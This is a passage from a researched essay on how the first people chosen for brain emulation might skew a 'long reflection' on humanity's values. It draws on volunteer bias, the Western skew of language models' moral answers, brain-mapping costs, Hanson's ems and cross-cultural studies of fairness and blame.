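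Volunteering can also create false genetic associations. *Correcting for volunteer bias in GWAS increases SNP effect sizes* recounts that in UK Biobank and the database of 23andMe, a company that sells DNA tests, a person's sex appears to be partly heritable through chromosomes other than X and Y. No known biological mechanism could produce this. The likely explanation is that some variants affect people's willingness to take part, and affect men and women differently. The pattern doesn't appear in databases that enrol people more passively. Correcting for volunteering in UK Biobank raises estimates of genetic effects and heritability. *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability* describes similar work in which weighting substantially changed estimates for social and behavioural traits, which are presumably closer to moral attitudes than blood pressure is.

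If genes influence who takes part, as this finding suggests, volunteers probably differ from other people in temperament as well as in income and schooling. The differences in temperament would remain even if a project recruited the same number of people from every country and social class.

### Whose writing trained the language models

Online text is an unrepresentative sample even though nobody had to volunteer for a study to be included. People who can't read or have no internet connection write none of it. People who post a lot also count for more than people who post rarely, even if both hold their opinions equally firmly.

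Atari, Xue and colleagues made an early attempt to find out whom the resulting models resemble in *Which Humans?* (2023). They gave OpenAI's GPT psychological measures and compared its responses with data from many countries. The model was an outlier on these measures. On tasks that test styles of thinking, it most resembled people from WEIRD societies, and the resemblance fell off quickly with cultural distance from those societies. They reported a correlation of −0.70, which means that cultural distance accounts for about half of the variation in how closely the model resembled each population. The entry on WEIRD in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists the United States, New Zealand and Germany as the closest countries, and says the model didn't resemble people in Africa and the Middle East. Henrich wrote that entry and is also an author of *Which Humans?*, so the entry isn't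 independent confirmation.

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) compared five versions of GPT, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, with the World Values Survey, in which representative samples from dozens of countries answer the same questions. All five models' answers were close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Asking a model to answer as someone from a particular country improved the match for 71% to 81% of countries. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and current models may behave differently.

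Another test asked models to estimate other people's morality rather than give their own opinions. PsyPost's *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* reports that the models overestimated the moral concerns of people in Western countries, such as the United States and Australia, and underestimated those of people in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The models had presumably read more about Indonesia than any Californian ever will, so wide reading evidently doesn't guarantee accuracy. This bears on a possible defence of a narrow panel, that its members could study other cultures and speak up for people who aren't there. Emulated people might do better than the models, since they could ask questions and notice their own ignorance.

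It is less clear how much of the error comes from the text. After training models on text, companies train them further using written guidelines and ratings from paid workers, which could add a skew or reduce one. The way the error is measured also has limits. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) reduces each of 55 countries to its average answer on each of 19 moral questions, and acknowledges that averages can hide minority views. If a country is split evenly over divorce, its average falls in the middle, and a model could match that average perfectly while giving an answer that few people there might give.

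### What mapping a brain costs now

The largest brain that scientists have completely mapped is a fly's. According to MIT's McGovern Institute, it is the size of a poppy seed, and mapping it took hundreds of scientists six years. Zanichelli and colleagues think faithful emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars. A human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fly's.

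The most detailed published budget is for mapping all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain. The Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, made the estimate in 2023, according to Asimov Press. Taking the images would occupy twenty electron microscopes for about five years and cost $200–300 million. People would then have to check the software's tracing of each neuron, which would cost another $7–21 billion. The total is $100–300 per neuron. At the same cost per neuron, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost roughly $9–26 trillion.

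This is far above the $100 billion in *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, but that figure is a budget marked on a chart, not a present price. The chart shows the cost per neuron falling from about $16,000 in 1986 towards $1 by 2030, and at $1 a neuron a human brain would cost $86 billion. Whether the price falls that far depends mainly on software, because human proofreading accounts for at least 97% of the Wellcome budget. Imaging would also have to become cheaper, because at Wellcome's rate the images alone would cost $250–370 billion for a human brain. The 2026 memo's estimate of $4 billion is even lower than the chart's figures for a human brain.

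None of these figures includes recording the living brain's activity. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* describes a widening gap between researchers' ability to map neural connections and their much more limited ability to record neural activity.

### Which causes would carry over

Cost would limit emulation differently from how it limits MRI research. Poor countries do little MRI research partly because they can't afford to buy and run the scanners. At $86 billion a brain, almost no one in any country could pay for their own scan, so the difference between an ordinary American's savings and an ordinary Malawian's would be irrelevant. The money would have to come from governments, very large companies or a handful of billionaires. Judging by Duncan and Rae's map of imaging research, those funders would mostly be in countries that already spend heavily on science. Rich countries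 would therefore probably control the first scans, though they wouldn't necessarily scan their own citizens.

The location of the equipment should matter much less for emulation than for MRI. A hospital scanner serves people who live near it, but a few dozen people could fly to the world's only emulation laboratory. Location might matter more if recording brain activity took many sessions. A retired professor could probably move near the laboratory for a year more easily than a farmer with children and a harvest to bring in, even if the project paid for everything.

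An emulation project would save almost nothing by recruiting whoever is near, but the experience of genetics suggests that it might do so anyway. Researchers could have obtained DNA samples from far more places than they did, but they hadn't built relationships with the people there and often hadn't earned their trust. An emulation project would be asking for much more than a blood sample. But it could fix the size of its panel, whereas the African share of genetic data stayed small partly because the European collections kept growing. If Africans held ten of fifty seats, they would remain a fifth of the panel however many people volunteered elsewhere.

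Even if a panel had an ideal mix of members, some might be emulated less faithfully than others. Since recording lags behind mapping, the announcement of the 2025 report calls for methods of inferring how neurons behave from their structure and molecules. Researchers would presumably develop these methods on the first brains they could record well. If the link between structure and behaviour varies across populations, as the link between genetic markers and traits does, the methods would work best for people like those first subjects. There is no direct evidence that neurons vary in this way. The differences in cortical surface area are much coarser, and the basic workings of a neuron may well be the same everywhere. A project could check this by recording a varied group of people early on.

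Volunteer bias seems the most likely of the four causes to carry over to emulation, and destructive scanning would make it worse. UK Biobank invited people to an assessment visit, and about one in eighteen agreed. An emulation project might ask people to die, or to do something that many of them would regard as dying. Volunteers are usually healthier than average, but that could reverse, since the offer might appeal most to the terminally ill. Volunteers could still be more educated than average, because people who have read about emulation are more likely to trust it. Both predictions are guesses, as nobody has made such an offer.

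Weighting, the usual remedy, would fail if everyone who holds a certain religious view of death refused to be scanned, because the panel would have nobody with that view whose answers could be given more weight. Weighting worked for UK Biobank because its volunteers included at least some people of nearly every kind that the census recorded. Scanning brains after a natural death would add some of the people who refused, because a person can donate a brain without expecting to survive as a copy. But it would not add those who object to anyone making a copy of them, and their reasons might be among the things that a panel on humanity's values ought to hear.

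## Three ways the first people to be emulated might be chosen

Once everyone who objects to scanning has refused, an emulation project would still have to choose among the rest. It might choose those with money or connections, those whose copies would do the most valuable work, or those who seem best at moral reasoning. Each method would favour people with a different set of values.

### People with money or connections

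Hardly anyone could afford a scan, so the first people emulated would probably be a few very rich people and people the funders and engineers already knew.

The engineers might want places themselves. In September 2025 Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Waterloo, published the post *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, which argues that the only way to build a machine that truly shares a person's goals may be to build it around an emulation of that person. In the comments, Wyeth says his goal is to become one of the early emulations and shape their culture and regulations, though he wants many other people emulated too. But anyone who helps develop the technology would hear about the places long before a farmer in Malawi did.

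Cryonics shows on a small scale how selection by access might work. A handful of organisations, mostly in the United States, have frozen several hundred people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Customers typically pay tens of thousands of dollars or more. An emulation project might well start with these brains, since slicing up a dead person's brain raises fewer legal problems than slicing up a living person's, though many of them may be too damaged to use. The first people emulated would then be mostly Americans who could afford cryonics and had bet on an idea that few others took seriously.

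Surveys of the technology industry give some idea of what such people value. In *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2019) found that founders of American technology companies were liberal on social issues and redistribution but opposed government regulation, a rare combination among other wealthy Americans. If a panel of founders concluded, after a thousand years of thought, that humanity should share its wealth generously and avoid regulating inventors, it would be hard to tell whether they had reached that view by deliberating or had held it from the start.

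Early volunteers would also be unusually willing to take risks, because the first scans would probably destroy the brain and might not produce a working copy. Their risk tolerance could affect the panel's conclusions more than their politics would. The long reflection is meant to avoid irreversible mistakes, and people who had risked their lives on an untested procedure might be too willing to risk such mistakes on everyone's behalf.

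One commenter on Wyeth's post describes meeting a charming chief executive who seemed to place no moral value on anyone else, and argues that a perfect emulation of such a person would be dangerous because it was perfect. Wyeth answers that he has in mind more than ten people, and eventually perhaps everyone, so the others could band together and enforce norms as people do now. This answer is reasonable if such people are rare, but it doesn't help with a mistaken belief that nearly everyone in the group shares.

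### Workers worth copying

The economist Robin Hanson expects the job market to determine who is emulated. In his book *The Age of Em* (2016; "em" is short for an emulated person), he argues that because anyone can copy software, once one excellent lawyer has been scanned, an employer can run a copy of her in every legal job for the price of the hardware. Employers would then have no reason to hire a merely good lawyer. This competition would leave perhaps a thousand "clans", each consisting of all the copies of one original person.

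A random sample of a thousand people could represent humanity well enough for many purposes, and polls of about that size usually fall within three percentage points of the truth. But Hanson's thousand would be the winners of a competition for work. Oesterheld's *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations* collects Hanson's predictions about these winners and adds others. Productive people today tend to be married, extroverted, conscientious and emotionally stable. Intelligent people tend to be patient and law-abiding, and to favour trade with foreigners. Most emulated workers would be at least 40 to 50 years old, when productivity peaks, and most might be men, since men are more often workaholics. Their religion is harder to predict, because religious people seem to be more productive but less innovative, and Hanson expects religions to adapt to the new conditions.

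#### Why Hanson expects farmers' values

Hanson predicts that emulated workers would hold what he calls farmer-like values. In his account, humans spent most of their history as foragers, who shared food and disliked taking orders. Farming required people to do dull work, obey superiors and defend land, and religion and social pressure taught them to accept this. Wealth weakens that pressure, so people in rich countries have drifted back towards the values of foragers, which he associates with modern liberals. He expects this drift to reverse among emulated workers, who would earn barely enough to cover their running costs because an employer could always make another copy.

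In the passages Oesterheld quotes, farmer-like people place more value than we do on self-sacrifice, religion, patriotism and hard work, and less on self-expression, tolerance and pleasure. They more readily accept hierarchy, including hereditary elites and ranking by gender, age and class. They are also less troubled by violence against foreigners, slaves or animals.

Hanson also argues from differences between countries today. Changes in wealth seem to change a country's culture, so people living near subsistence should come to resemble people in poor nations. He also expects emulated workers' values to be closer to those of Eastern nations, because Eastern economies are growing faster and Eastern values may be more common in dense places. On this view, emulated workers would care about money, technology, thrift and authority, and would want the state to intervene in the economy and protect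 local jobs. The argument from growth is weak, because poor countries, whatever their values, can grow quickly by adopting technology that richer ones already have. "Eastern" also covers a large part of humanity, whose members disagree about many things.

If Hanson is right, a panel of these workers would be educated and industrialized but poor. It would not be very democratic either, since its members would accept hereditary rank and lack interest in political participation. The panel would be badly skewed without being WEIRD, so organisers who checked only for an excess of rich Westerners might be satisfied with it.

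#### Whether a panel would inherit those values

Most of Hanson's reasons for expecting farmer-like values concern how people would live after emulation. The people scanned would belong to today's elite, and many would be rich and liberal. If a project recruited them directly and kept them comfortable while they deliberated, his argument gives little reason to think their values would change. His prediction would apply to a panel only if its members came from an economy of emulated workers that had already been running for some time.

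Poverty also might not change them at all. Hanson cites the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel on how wealth affects culture. Inglehart thought that people form their basic values mostly while growing up, so prosperity changes a society mainly as younger generations replace older ones. Someone scanned at fifty after a comfortable life might therefore remain liberal through decades of poverty. Hanson could reply that competition would change the population even if no individual changed, because employers would make more copies of clans with farmer-like values if those clans worked harder.

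Competition for jobs could also select directly for people's moral views. Oesterheld points out that some jobs would call for short-lived copies. Workers who refused to make such copies of themselves would lose those jobs to workers who agreed. Workers who thought a life with almost no leisure wasn't worth living would also leave fewer copies than those who thought it was. Over time, emulated people might come to believe that the clan matters morally and that the death of one copy hardly does, much as some people care more about the survival of a species than about the animals in it.

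A long reflection would have to answer these questions, since what humanity should do with the far future depends partly on which lives are worth creating. Suppose 95% of emulated people said a short life of hard work was well worth having. This would be poor evidence that they were right, because people who disagreed would have left few copies to ask. Giving each clan one vote would correct for the number of copies, but it would still leave out people who had refused at the start and never founded a clan.

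Other predictions on the list conflict. Emulated people would have no need to eat animals or test drugs on them, and Oesterheld suggests that they might care about animals more than we do because they would have no harm to excuse. Farmer-like values, however, would make them care less. People around fifty tend to support war less than younger people do, but farmer-like people are more comfortable with it. Emulated people could control their surroundings and even their own brains, so they might suffer very little, which could make them less concerned about suffering in others. Nobody knows how strong any of these effects would be, so we can't estimate their combined effect.

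The selection could become much harsher if employers found that children adapted better to life as emulations. Oesterheld notes that this might favor ruthless countries and the children of psychopathic parents, who are more likely to be psychopathic themselves.

Oesterheld has reservations about the whole exercise. He expects more regulation than Hanson does, and thinks that AI not modelled on a brain may plausibly arrive first and prevent an age of emulations. He recommends letting the arguments about values shift one's probabilities by "single percentage points at most". He is cautious partly because he was trying to guess what civilizations elsewhere in the multiverse might value. Predictions for Earth alone should be somewhat safer, but he considers those very difficult too.

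### People who reason well about morality

Organizers who want good answers might choose good thinkers. This idea came up in the comments under Wyeth's post, but his plan is meant to stop AI from killing everyone, not to create a panel to speak for humanity. He says he doesn't believe in "human values", only in the values of particular people.

His critic in the exchange is almost certainly Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI and philosophy. The critic cites two posts as background on his thinking, and the LessWrong forum's topic page *Human-AI Safety* lists both under Dai's name.

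Dai points out that some emulated people might never work out what they ought to want. Wyeth replies that many people are already in that position. At worst, he says, a project would have to choose the first few batches of people for philosophical competence, so that a misconception didn't become permanent. Dai accepts that this would relieve his main fear, that people in control of whole galaxies might do something terrible with them or waste most of their potential. But he expects many people to oppose the plan because the candidates' values wouldn't represent humanity's or the opponents' own. For example, he says philosophical competence either causes atheism or is highly correlated with it, so atheists would be heavily overrepresented.

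Wyeth doesn't address this objection in his next comment. Dai had also asked why the first batch would bother to emulate anyone else once it had power. Wyeth answers that if he were in it, he would probably try to emulate "a lot of rationalists in the second batch" and would not take sole control. Rationalists here are members of the online community around LessWrong, a site for discussing reasoning and AI. Surveys of the site's readers have found that most are male and non-religious, and that Americans are the largest national group.

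This looks a lot like psychologists recruiting their own students. Wyeth would presumably choose rationalists because he trusts their judgment, while psychologists chose students because they were cheap, but in both cases the people doing the choosing end up with a sample from their own surroundings. The effect could also last for several batches. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that rationalists would give 90% of new places to other rationalists, and that everyone else would give them 5%. If a batch contains a share $x$ of rationalists and all its members have an equal say, the next batch contains

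$$0.9x + 0.05(1 - x)$$

If the first batch is all rationalists, their share falls to 90%, then 82%, then 74%. It would eventually settle at a third, but a panel of fifty would probably be full long before then.

#### Whether competence leads to atheism

Dai is right about professional philosophers, at least. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about two-thirds of them accepted or leaned towards atheism and fewer than a fifth leaned towards theism. Most of humanity is religious, so a panel of randomly chosen philosophers would roughly reverse humanity's balance of opinion on religion.

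Whether this would be a fault depends partly on the choice Dai leaves open. If thinking carefully about religion leads people to give it up, a panel might be mostly atheist because its members had thought carefully. But philosophers might tend to be atheists for some other reason, such as the universities where they train. The survey can't separate these explanations, because nearly all the philosophers in it either worked in English-speaking countries or published in English. An earlier version of the survey found that most specialists in the philosophy of religion were theists. This seems to count against the view that competence causes atheism, since these specialists have thought about the question more than other philosophers. But believers are probably more likely to choose that specialty in the first place.

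None of this matters for a panel whose job is to report what humanity values. The panel would misreport those values if it left out most religious people, even if they were all mistaken about God.

Dai's point about opposition is also more serious for the long reflection than for Wyeth's plan. Wyeth wants to prevent a catastrophe, and people might accept help from an unrepresentative group in an emergency. A long reflection works only if everyone waits for it to finish, and religious people would have little reason to wait for a panel that left most of them out.

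### Kohlberg's measure of moral reasoning

Selecting for competence requires a way to recognise it. Psychology's best-known attempt came from Lawrence Kohlberg, an American psychologist who began interviewing boys in the Chicago area in the 1950s. He read them short dilemmas. In the most famous one, a woman is dying of cancer, and a druggist is charging ten times what her medicine costs him to make. Her husband, Heinz, can't raise the money, and Kohlberg asked whether he should steal the drug.

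Kohlberg scored people on their reasons and ignored whether they said yes or no. He sorted the reasons into six stages, two at each of three levels. At the lowest level, people think about punishment and their own interests, and might say Heinz shouldn't steal because he could go to prison. At the middle level, they think about whether others would see Heinz as a good husband, or what would happen to society if everyone broke the law. At the top level, called postconventional, they ask whether the law itself is justified. They might argue that a right to life comes before a right to property, and that any fair system of laws would recognise this.

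The scale looks suitable for choosing deliberators. It measures how people argue, so two people can get the top score while disagreeing about what Heinz should do. A panel that had to question humanity's customs would also presumably need members who could question the ones they grew up with.

Snarey (1985), in *Cross-Cultural Universality of Social-Moral Development*, reviewed 45 studies from 27 countries that had used Kohlberg's method. The lower stages appeared almost everywhere. Some postconventional reasoning appeared in every Western urban sample and most non-Western urban samples, but in none of the small-scale societies. Even in Western cities, only a minority of people reached that level.

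A project that required postconventional reasoning would therefore have found nobody to choose in the villages these studies covered. It could still have chosen people from Delhi or Taipei, so the group might have looked diverse by nationality. But it would have left out people who had lived mostly among kin and neighbours, who were already the least likely to get in through money or connections.

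#### The case that the scale measures a Western ideal

Kohlberg's description of the top level relies heavily on Western philosophers such as Immanuel Kant and John Rawls, who put individual rights and fair agreements between free people at the centre of morality. Someone could think just as carefully and begin from obligations to a community. Snarey thought that the scoring system missed some mature reasoning of this kind, and drew examples from several societies. In one, a village leader in Papua New Guinea said that if nobody had helped the husband and he stole, the community had caused the problem. The leader was criticising the whole arrangement that made the theft necessary, which is roughly what postconventional reasoning is supposed to involve. But he appealed to shared responsibility, and Kohlberg's scheme tends to place appeals to the group in the middle of the scale.

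Lack of schooling can't explain all the low scores either. In their 2010 review, Henrich and colleagues mention research in which professors at Kuwait University scored lower than typical Western adults. Older professors there scored no higher than younger ones, unlike in the West. If university professors score below ordinary Americans, the test may well be measuring something besides the ability to reason.

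Scores on tests of moral reasoning may partly reflect politics. In 1983 the psychologists Nicholas Emler, Stanley Renwick and Bernadette Malone gave students a questionnaire based on Kohlberg's stages, in which people rate the importance of ready-made arguments. Left-wing students scored higher than right-wing ones. The researchers then asked students to fill it in again as a political radical would, and the right-wing students' scores went up. Evidently they could already recognise the higher-scoring arguments but had preferred others. Kohlberg's interviews are harder to fake than a questionnaire because people have to produce the arguments themselves. Still, a project that used such a questionnaire to choose the best moral thinkers would partly be choosing people for their political opinions.

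#### The case that it measures real development

The best evidence for Kohlberg's stages comes from following the same people over time. He and his colleagues interviewed many of the Chicago boys every few years into adulthood, and found that they almost always moved up one stage at a time and rarely went back. Snarey reviewed studies from other countries and found much the same order. If the stages were only a list of opinions that American professors liked, there would be no obvious reason for children in Turkey or Taiwan to pass through them in sequence.

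Kohlberg also argued on philosophical grounds that each stage could handle problems that defeated the one before. Someone who believes morality means obeying the law has no basis for criticizing an unjust law, but someone who can ask what laws are for does. On this view, a higher stage is better in the way algebra is better than arithmetic, regardless of which society developed it first.

Defenders can explain the results from villages without calling anyone backward. Carolyn Pope Edwards, who studied moral reasoning in Kenya, argued that people develop the kind of reasoning their institutions require. Where everyone knows everyone, disputes depend on relationships and reputations, and people would have little use for a theory of legitimate law. People who deal with courts and governments need to think about how a system should treat strangers. A panel on humanity's future would make decisions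 that affect vast numbers of strangers, so it may need the second kind of reasoning more than the first.

The defence works better for the lower stages than for the top level. Researchers have seen people in many societies pass through the first four stages in order, but far fewer have reached the fifth, and Kohlberg eventually stopped scoring the sixth because hardly anyone reached it. A test for selecting deliberators would depend on the top level, which has the least evidence behind it. Edwards' explanation also makes the scale less useful as a general ranking. If villagers reason well about the problems they have, a low score shows that they have had little practice with other kinds of problems, and they would get plenty of that practice during a thousand years of deliberation.

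The scale probably measures a real ability to think about rules from outside them, but it also measures a preference for conclusions that usually put individual rights before duties to the group. A psychologist studying children can accept this, but the organisers of a panel could not easily do so, because the proper balance between individuals and groups is one of the things the panel is supposed to work out.

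### How the panels would differ

The likely profiles below are guesses, and the first two depend heavily on when the deliberation begins.

| Chosen for | Likely members | Likely values | Biggest uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Rich people, engineers and their friends, mostly in countries that spend heavily on science | Secular, socially liberal, willing to take risks | Whom the funders and engineers happen to know |
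| Productivity | Copies of about a thousand elite workers | Hard-working, respectful of hierarchy, unconcerned about the death of one copy | Whether poverty would change the values of people scanned as adults |
| Competence | People who reason as philosophers do | Secular, focused on individual rights and general principles | Whether the test measures skill or agreement |

The panels chosen for access and for competence would probably share many members. The judges of philosophical competence would mostly come from the same universities as the engineers, and might sincerely believe they had searched the world for the best minds. Wyeth's plans for his first two batches show how easily one method can lead to the other.

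Hanson's workers would disagree with the other two groups about hierarchy, and perhaps about religion. A panel combining all three groups would still consist entirely of people whom an employer, an investor or a philosopher had found impressive. Its secular and religious members could balance each other, so that its average answer to a question about God was close to humanity's, but it might include nobody who had ever herded cattle or settled a quarrel without a court.

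## Fairness, blame and purity outside Western samples

Leaving herders and villagers off a panel would do little harm if they made the same moral judgments as engineers and philosophers. Researchers have compared different groups' judgments using games about dividing money, stories about accidents, and stories about offensive but harmless acts, and each time some groups disagreed with others. Whether a long deliberation would resolve these disagreements depends on their source. If one side has its facts wrong, the two might agree after checking them. A rule that keeps the peace in a village without courts might serve no purpose for an emulated person. Disagreements of principle seem the most likely to last, so they matter most when choosing a panel.

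### Sharing money with a stranger

The ultimatum game has two players who never learn each other's identity. A researcher gives the first player real money, and she offers part of it to the second. They keep their shares if he accepts, but neither gets anything if he refuses. They play only once, so a second player who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, and a first player who expected this would offer as little as possible. The dictator game is the same except that the second player can't refuse. This makes it a purer test of fairness, because fear of refusal can't explain a generous offer.

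Players in industrialized societies, most of them students, typically offer 40% to 50% of the money in the ultimatum game and often refuse offers below about 30%. By the mid-1990s some researchers saw this as evidence of an evolved, universal taste for fairness. In 2000 Martin Nowak, Karen Page and Karl Sigmund tried to explain this behavior with a model of how strategies in the game would evolve. The results didn't match what students did when they modelled the game exactly as researchers run it, but did when they let players know how their partners had behaved in earlier rounds. They concluded that humans had evolved to play fair where their reputations were at stake and carried this habit into anonymous experiments.

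Henrich and colleagues ask what would have happened if Nowak and his co-authors had been Tsimane, from the Bolivian Amazon, and had collected all their data in Tsimane villages. The first version of their model, which predicted low offers that nobody refuses, would have fitted the data. They would have had no reason to add reputation, so they would have kept the simpler theory until somebody tested people elsewhere. A narrow sample can therefore mislead researchers about why people behave as they do, even if every measurement is accurate. A panel trying to work out what fairness is for could make the same mistake.

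Researchers on two linked projects ran these games and similar ones with thousands of people in 23 small-scale societies. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reported the first phase in *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001). Average ultimatum offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga, who farm in the Peruvian Amazon, to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Machiguenga almost never refused an offer, however low. Students' average offers fall inside this range, so the results don't cleanly separate small-scale societies from industrialized ones.

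The second phase included American adults who weren't students. They made the highest average offer in the dictator game, nearly twice that of the Tsimane or the Hadza, who are foragers in Tanzania. In the ultimatum game they came second to the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea. The researchers also calculated which offer would earn a first player the most money, given how often people in each society refused each amount. This offer is low where people accept almost anything and close to half the money where they refuse anything much smaller. The Americans tied with the Sursurunga at five times the figure for 70% of the other societies, which put them at or near the top on all three measures.

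In the dictator game, adults in Missouri gave 47% on average, while American first-year undergraduates gave 32%. If "nearly twice" means that the Hadza gave about 25%, the students were closer to the Hadza than to the Missouri adults. Testing students, as psychologists usually do, would have made Americans look more typical of humanity on this measure than they are.

In almost half of the societies, people also became more likely to refuse as offers got too generous. Researchers had not seen this among students, but they have since found it in Russia and China, and more weakly among ordinary adults in Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands. Henrich and colleagues say that attempts to explain it as confusion have failed. Such refusals were common in parts of New Guinea in the first phase, and the researchers pointed out that accepting a large gift there puts the receiver in the giver's debt.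 Someone who refuses 70% to avoid that debt may not be rejecting fairness.

#### Why offers differ

Across societies, greater participation in markets and membership in a world religion such as Islam or Christianity each independently predicted higher offers. Together they accounted for much of the variation. People in larger communities were more willing to punish low offers. Henrich and colleagues suggest that the games measure norms for dealing with money and strangers, which spread as markets and large settlements grew. This is plausible, but a correlation across a couple of dozen societies can't show that markets came first, since people who already dealt fairly with strangers would have found it easier to trade.

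If the explanation is right, the differences in offers mostly reflect circumstances. The Hadza share the meat of large animals widely, so their low offers in an anonymous cash game are weak evidence that they value sharing less than people in Missouri do. They have had little need for a rule about what to give a stranger they can't see and will never meet. A Hadza member of a panel could still have much to say about how humanity should divide its wealth, and their views might be more egalitarian than anything the Americans proposed.

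Results from a different game, played by university students in industrialized countries, were mixed. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) let members of a small group pay into a shared pot over ten rounds. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally, so everyone did best if everyone paid in, but each player was tempted to keep his own money. Players could also spend money to take money from others. In about half the countries, many players punished people who had contributed more than they had. This was rare in the United States, Britain, Australia and Switzerland, and also in the Chinese sample. But after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and similar differences, players everywhere were about equally willing to punish those who contributed less. They seem to have agreed that freeloading is wrong but disagreed about how to treat someone whose generosity makes others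 look bad.

### How far an innocent mind excuses

Most people in rich Western countries think it matters a great deal whether someone did harm on purpose. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, tested whether people elsewhere agree. They told 322 people in eight small-scale societies and two Western ones short stories in which a person hit somebody, poisoned a village well, took another person's bag or broke a food taboo. Some versions described the act as deliberate or gave the person a motive for it, while others described it as an accident or gave the person a reason to avoid it. Listeners rated how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved, and how it would affect the person's reputation.

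On average, bad intentions made the odds of a rating one point harsher on a five-point scale about five times as high. Intentions mattered most in Los Angeles and in Storozhnitsa, a rural community in Ukraine. They had no statistically significant effect overall among the Himba, who herd cattle in Namibia, or the people of Yasawa in Fiji. The other six societies, the Hadza, the Tsimane, the Martu of Australia, the Shuar of Ecuador, the Karo Batak of Indonesia and the Sursurunga, fell in between.

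Barrett and colleagues say that in some cases intentions played no role at all, which is probably too strong as a description of whole societies. The study had only about 32 people in each society, and roughly eight of them would have heard the deliberate version of any one story, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. The statistical model also suggests that the claim is too strong. The average effect of intent is 1.62 on a log-odds scale, with a standard deviation of 0.51 between societies. A society where intent had no effect would be more than three standard deviations below the average, and two such societies among ten would be surprising. By the same figures, intent would multiply the odds by about three in a society one standard deviation below the average, and by about eight in a society one standard deviation above it.

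The effect of intent also depended on the kind of wrong. Bad intentions multiplied the odds of a harsher rating by 20 for theft and by 7 for poisoning a well, but only by 1.5 for breaking a food taboo, an effect that was not quite statistically significant. The ten societies disagreed more about how much intent matters in theft than about anything else in the study, though someone in Los Angeles may feel certain that a man who picks up the wrong bag by mistake isn't a thief. They hardly disagreed about the small part intent plays in a broken taboo.

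#### Clans, courts and other people's minds

The anthropologist Dan Sperber, in *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment*, argued that the study had serious weaknesses in its theory and methods. Villagers might, for example, have misunderstood a foreign researcher's stories. To check whether the results reflected something real, Curtin, Barrett and colleagues (2020), in *Kinship intensity and the use of mental states in moral judgment*, searched anthropologists' descriptions of 146 societies for strict liability, which means holding a person responsible for harm whether or not he intended it. The descriptions had enough information to assess 38 of the societies. Strict liability was clearly present in 16 and absent in 12, and the evidence was partial or unclear in the other 10. The practice appeared among foragers, herders and farmers in many parts of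 the world.

These numbers probably overstate how common strict liability is, because a Western anthropologist is more likely to write down a rule that surprises him. Still, anthropologists were recording strict liability long before the experiment, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain everything that Barrett and colleagues found.

Curtin and colleagues argue that kinship explains much of the difference. In some societies people marry cousins, live with extended families and depend on a clan for land and protection. Suppose a man from one clan kills a man from another. The killer's relatives are sure it was an accident, the dead man's relatives are sure it was murder, and everyone who might judge belongs to one side or the other. Both sides agree that the man is dead, so a rule that bases compensation on the outcome could prevent a war that an argument over motives would start. People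 in these societies also know one another's families and obligations well, so they may have less need to guess at motives when deciding whom to trust.

The researchers scored each of Barrett's ten societies on the strength of its kinship ties and found that these scores explained a substantial part of the differences in how much people relied on intent. The result supports the theory only modestly, because there are just ten societies and those with weak kinship ties are also likely to have more schools and courts. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, a review of this research, points out that people everywhere, not just in clan societies, judge by actions and outcomes alone in some contexts. American law does so for a few offences, such as statutory rape.

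If Curtin and colleagues are right, some of the disagreement over blame comes from the lack of a neutral judge, which could change. An experiment in Fiji suggests that judgments of blame can shift quickly. Many people there follow a norm against speculating about what others are thinking. Indigenous Fijians gave more weight to intentions in their moral judgments after Rita McNamara and her colleagues prompted them to think about thoughts. A view that changes after a short prompt is probably not a fixed principle. But nobody knows how long the change lasted, and the opposite prompt might change Westerners' judgments too.

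Other disagreements come from different beliefs about what will happen. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, describe how people in Madagascar respond to incest. People there expect a catastrophe even if the couple didn't know they were related. Innocent people may suffer, and the whole community has to repair the damage. They understand that intent matters to blame, even in cases of incest, though their response can look to outsiders like indifference to intent. They treat the danger as a separate question, much as a doctor might quarantine a traveller who didn't know she was infectious. Someone who stopped believing in the catastrophe could give up the repairs without changing any moral principle.

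The remaining difference may be over what a judgment of wrongdoing is for. A person can believe that an accidental killer is innocent and still think he owes the victim's family cattle. Western legal systems separate punishment from compensation, and a listener who doesn't separate them could give a harsh answer to a question about punishment because he was thinking of compensation for the victim's children. Participants in the experiment could only choose a point on a scale, whereas people on a panel could explain this to one another.

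### Wrongs without a victim

The stories about theft and poisoning involve a victim. The anthropologist Richard Shweder and his colleagues argued that psychologists had neglected much of morality by concentrating on such cases. From interviews in the Indian temple town of Bhubaneswar, they described three kinds of moral thinking. The ethic of autonomy concerns harm, rights and justice, and treats people as individuals with preferences. The ethic of community concerns the duties that come with a person's place in a family or society. The ethic of divinity treats people as bearers of something holy, who can degrade themselves through what they eat, whom they sleep with or how clean they keep their bodies. Henrich and colleagues report that college-educated Americans reason almost entirely within the ethic of autonomy, while Americans without a college education also use the other two.

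In one of Shweder's examples, an eldest son has his hair cut and eats chicken the day after his father dies. Americans generally saw nothing wrong with this, but people in Bhubaneswar thought it a grave offence. The psychologist Elliot Turiel pointed out that people in Bhubaneswar believed the son's behaviour could harm his father's soul. They might therefore have shared the Americans' principle that it is wrong to hurt people and differed only over what hurts the dead. If Turiel was right, disagreements about purity would be about facts rather than moral principles.

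#### The dog and the flag

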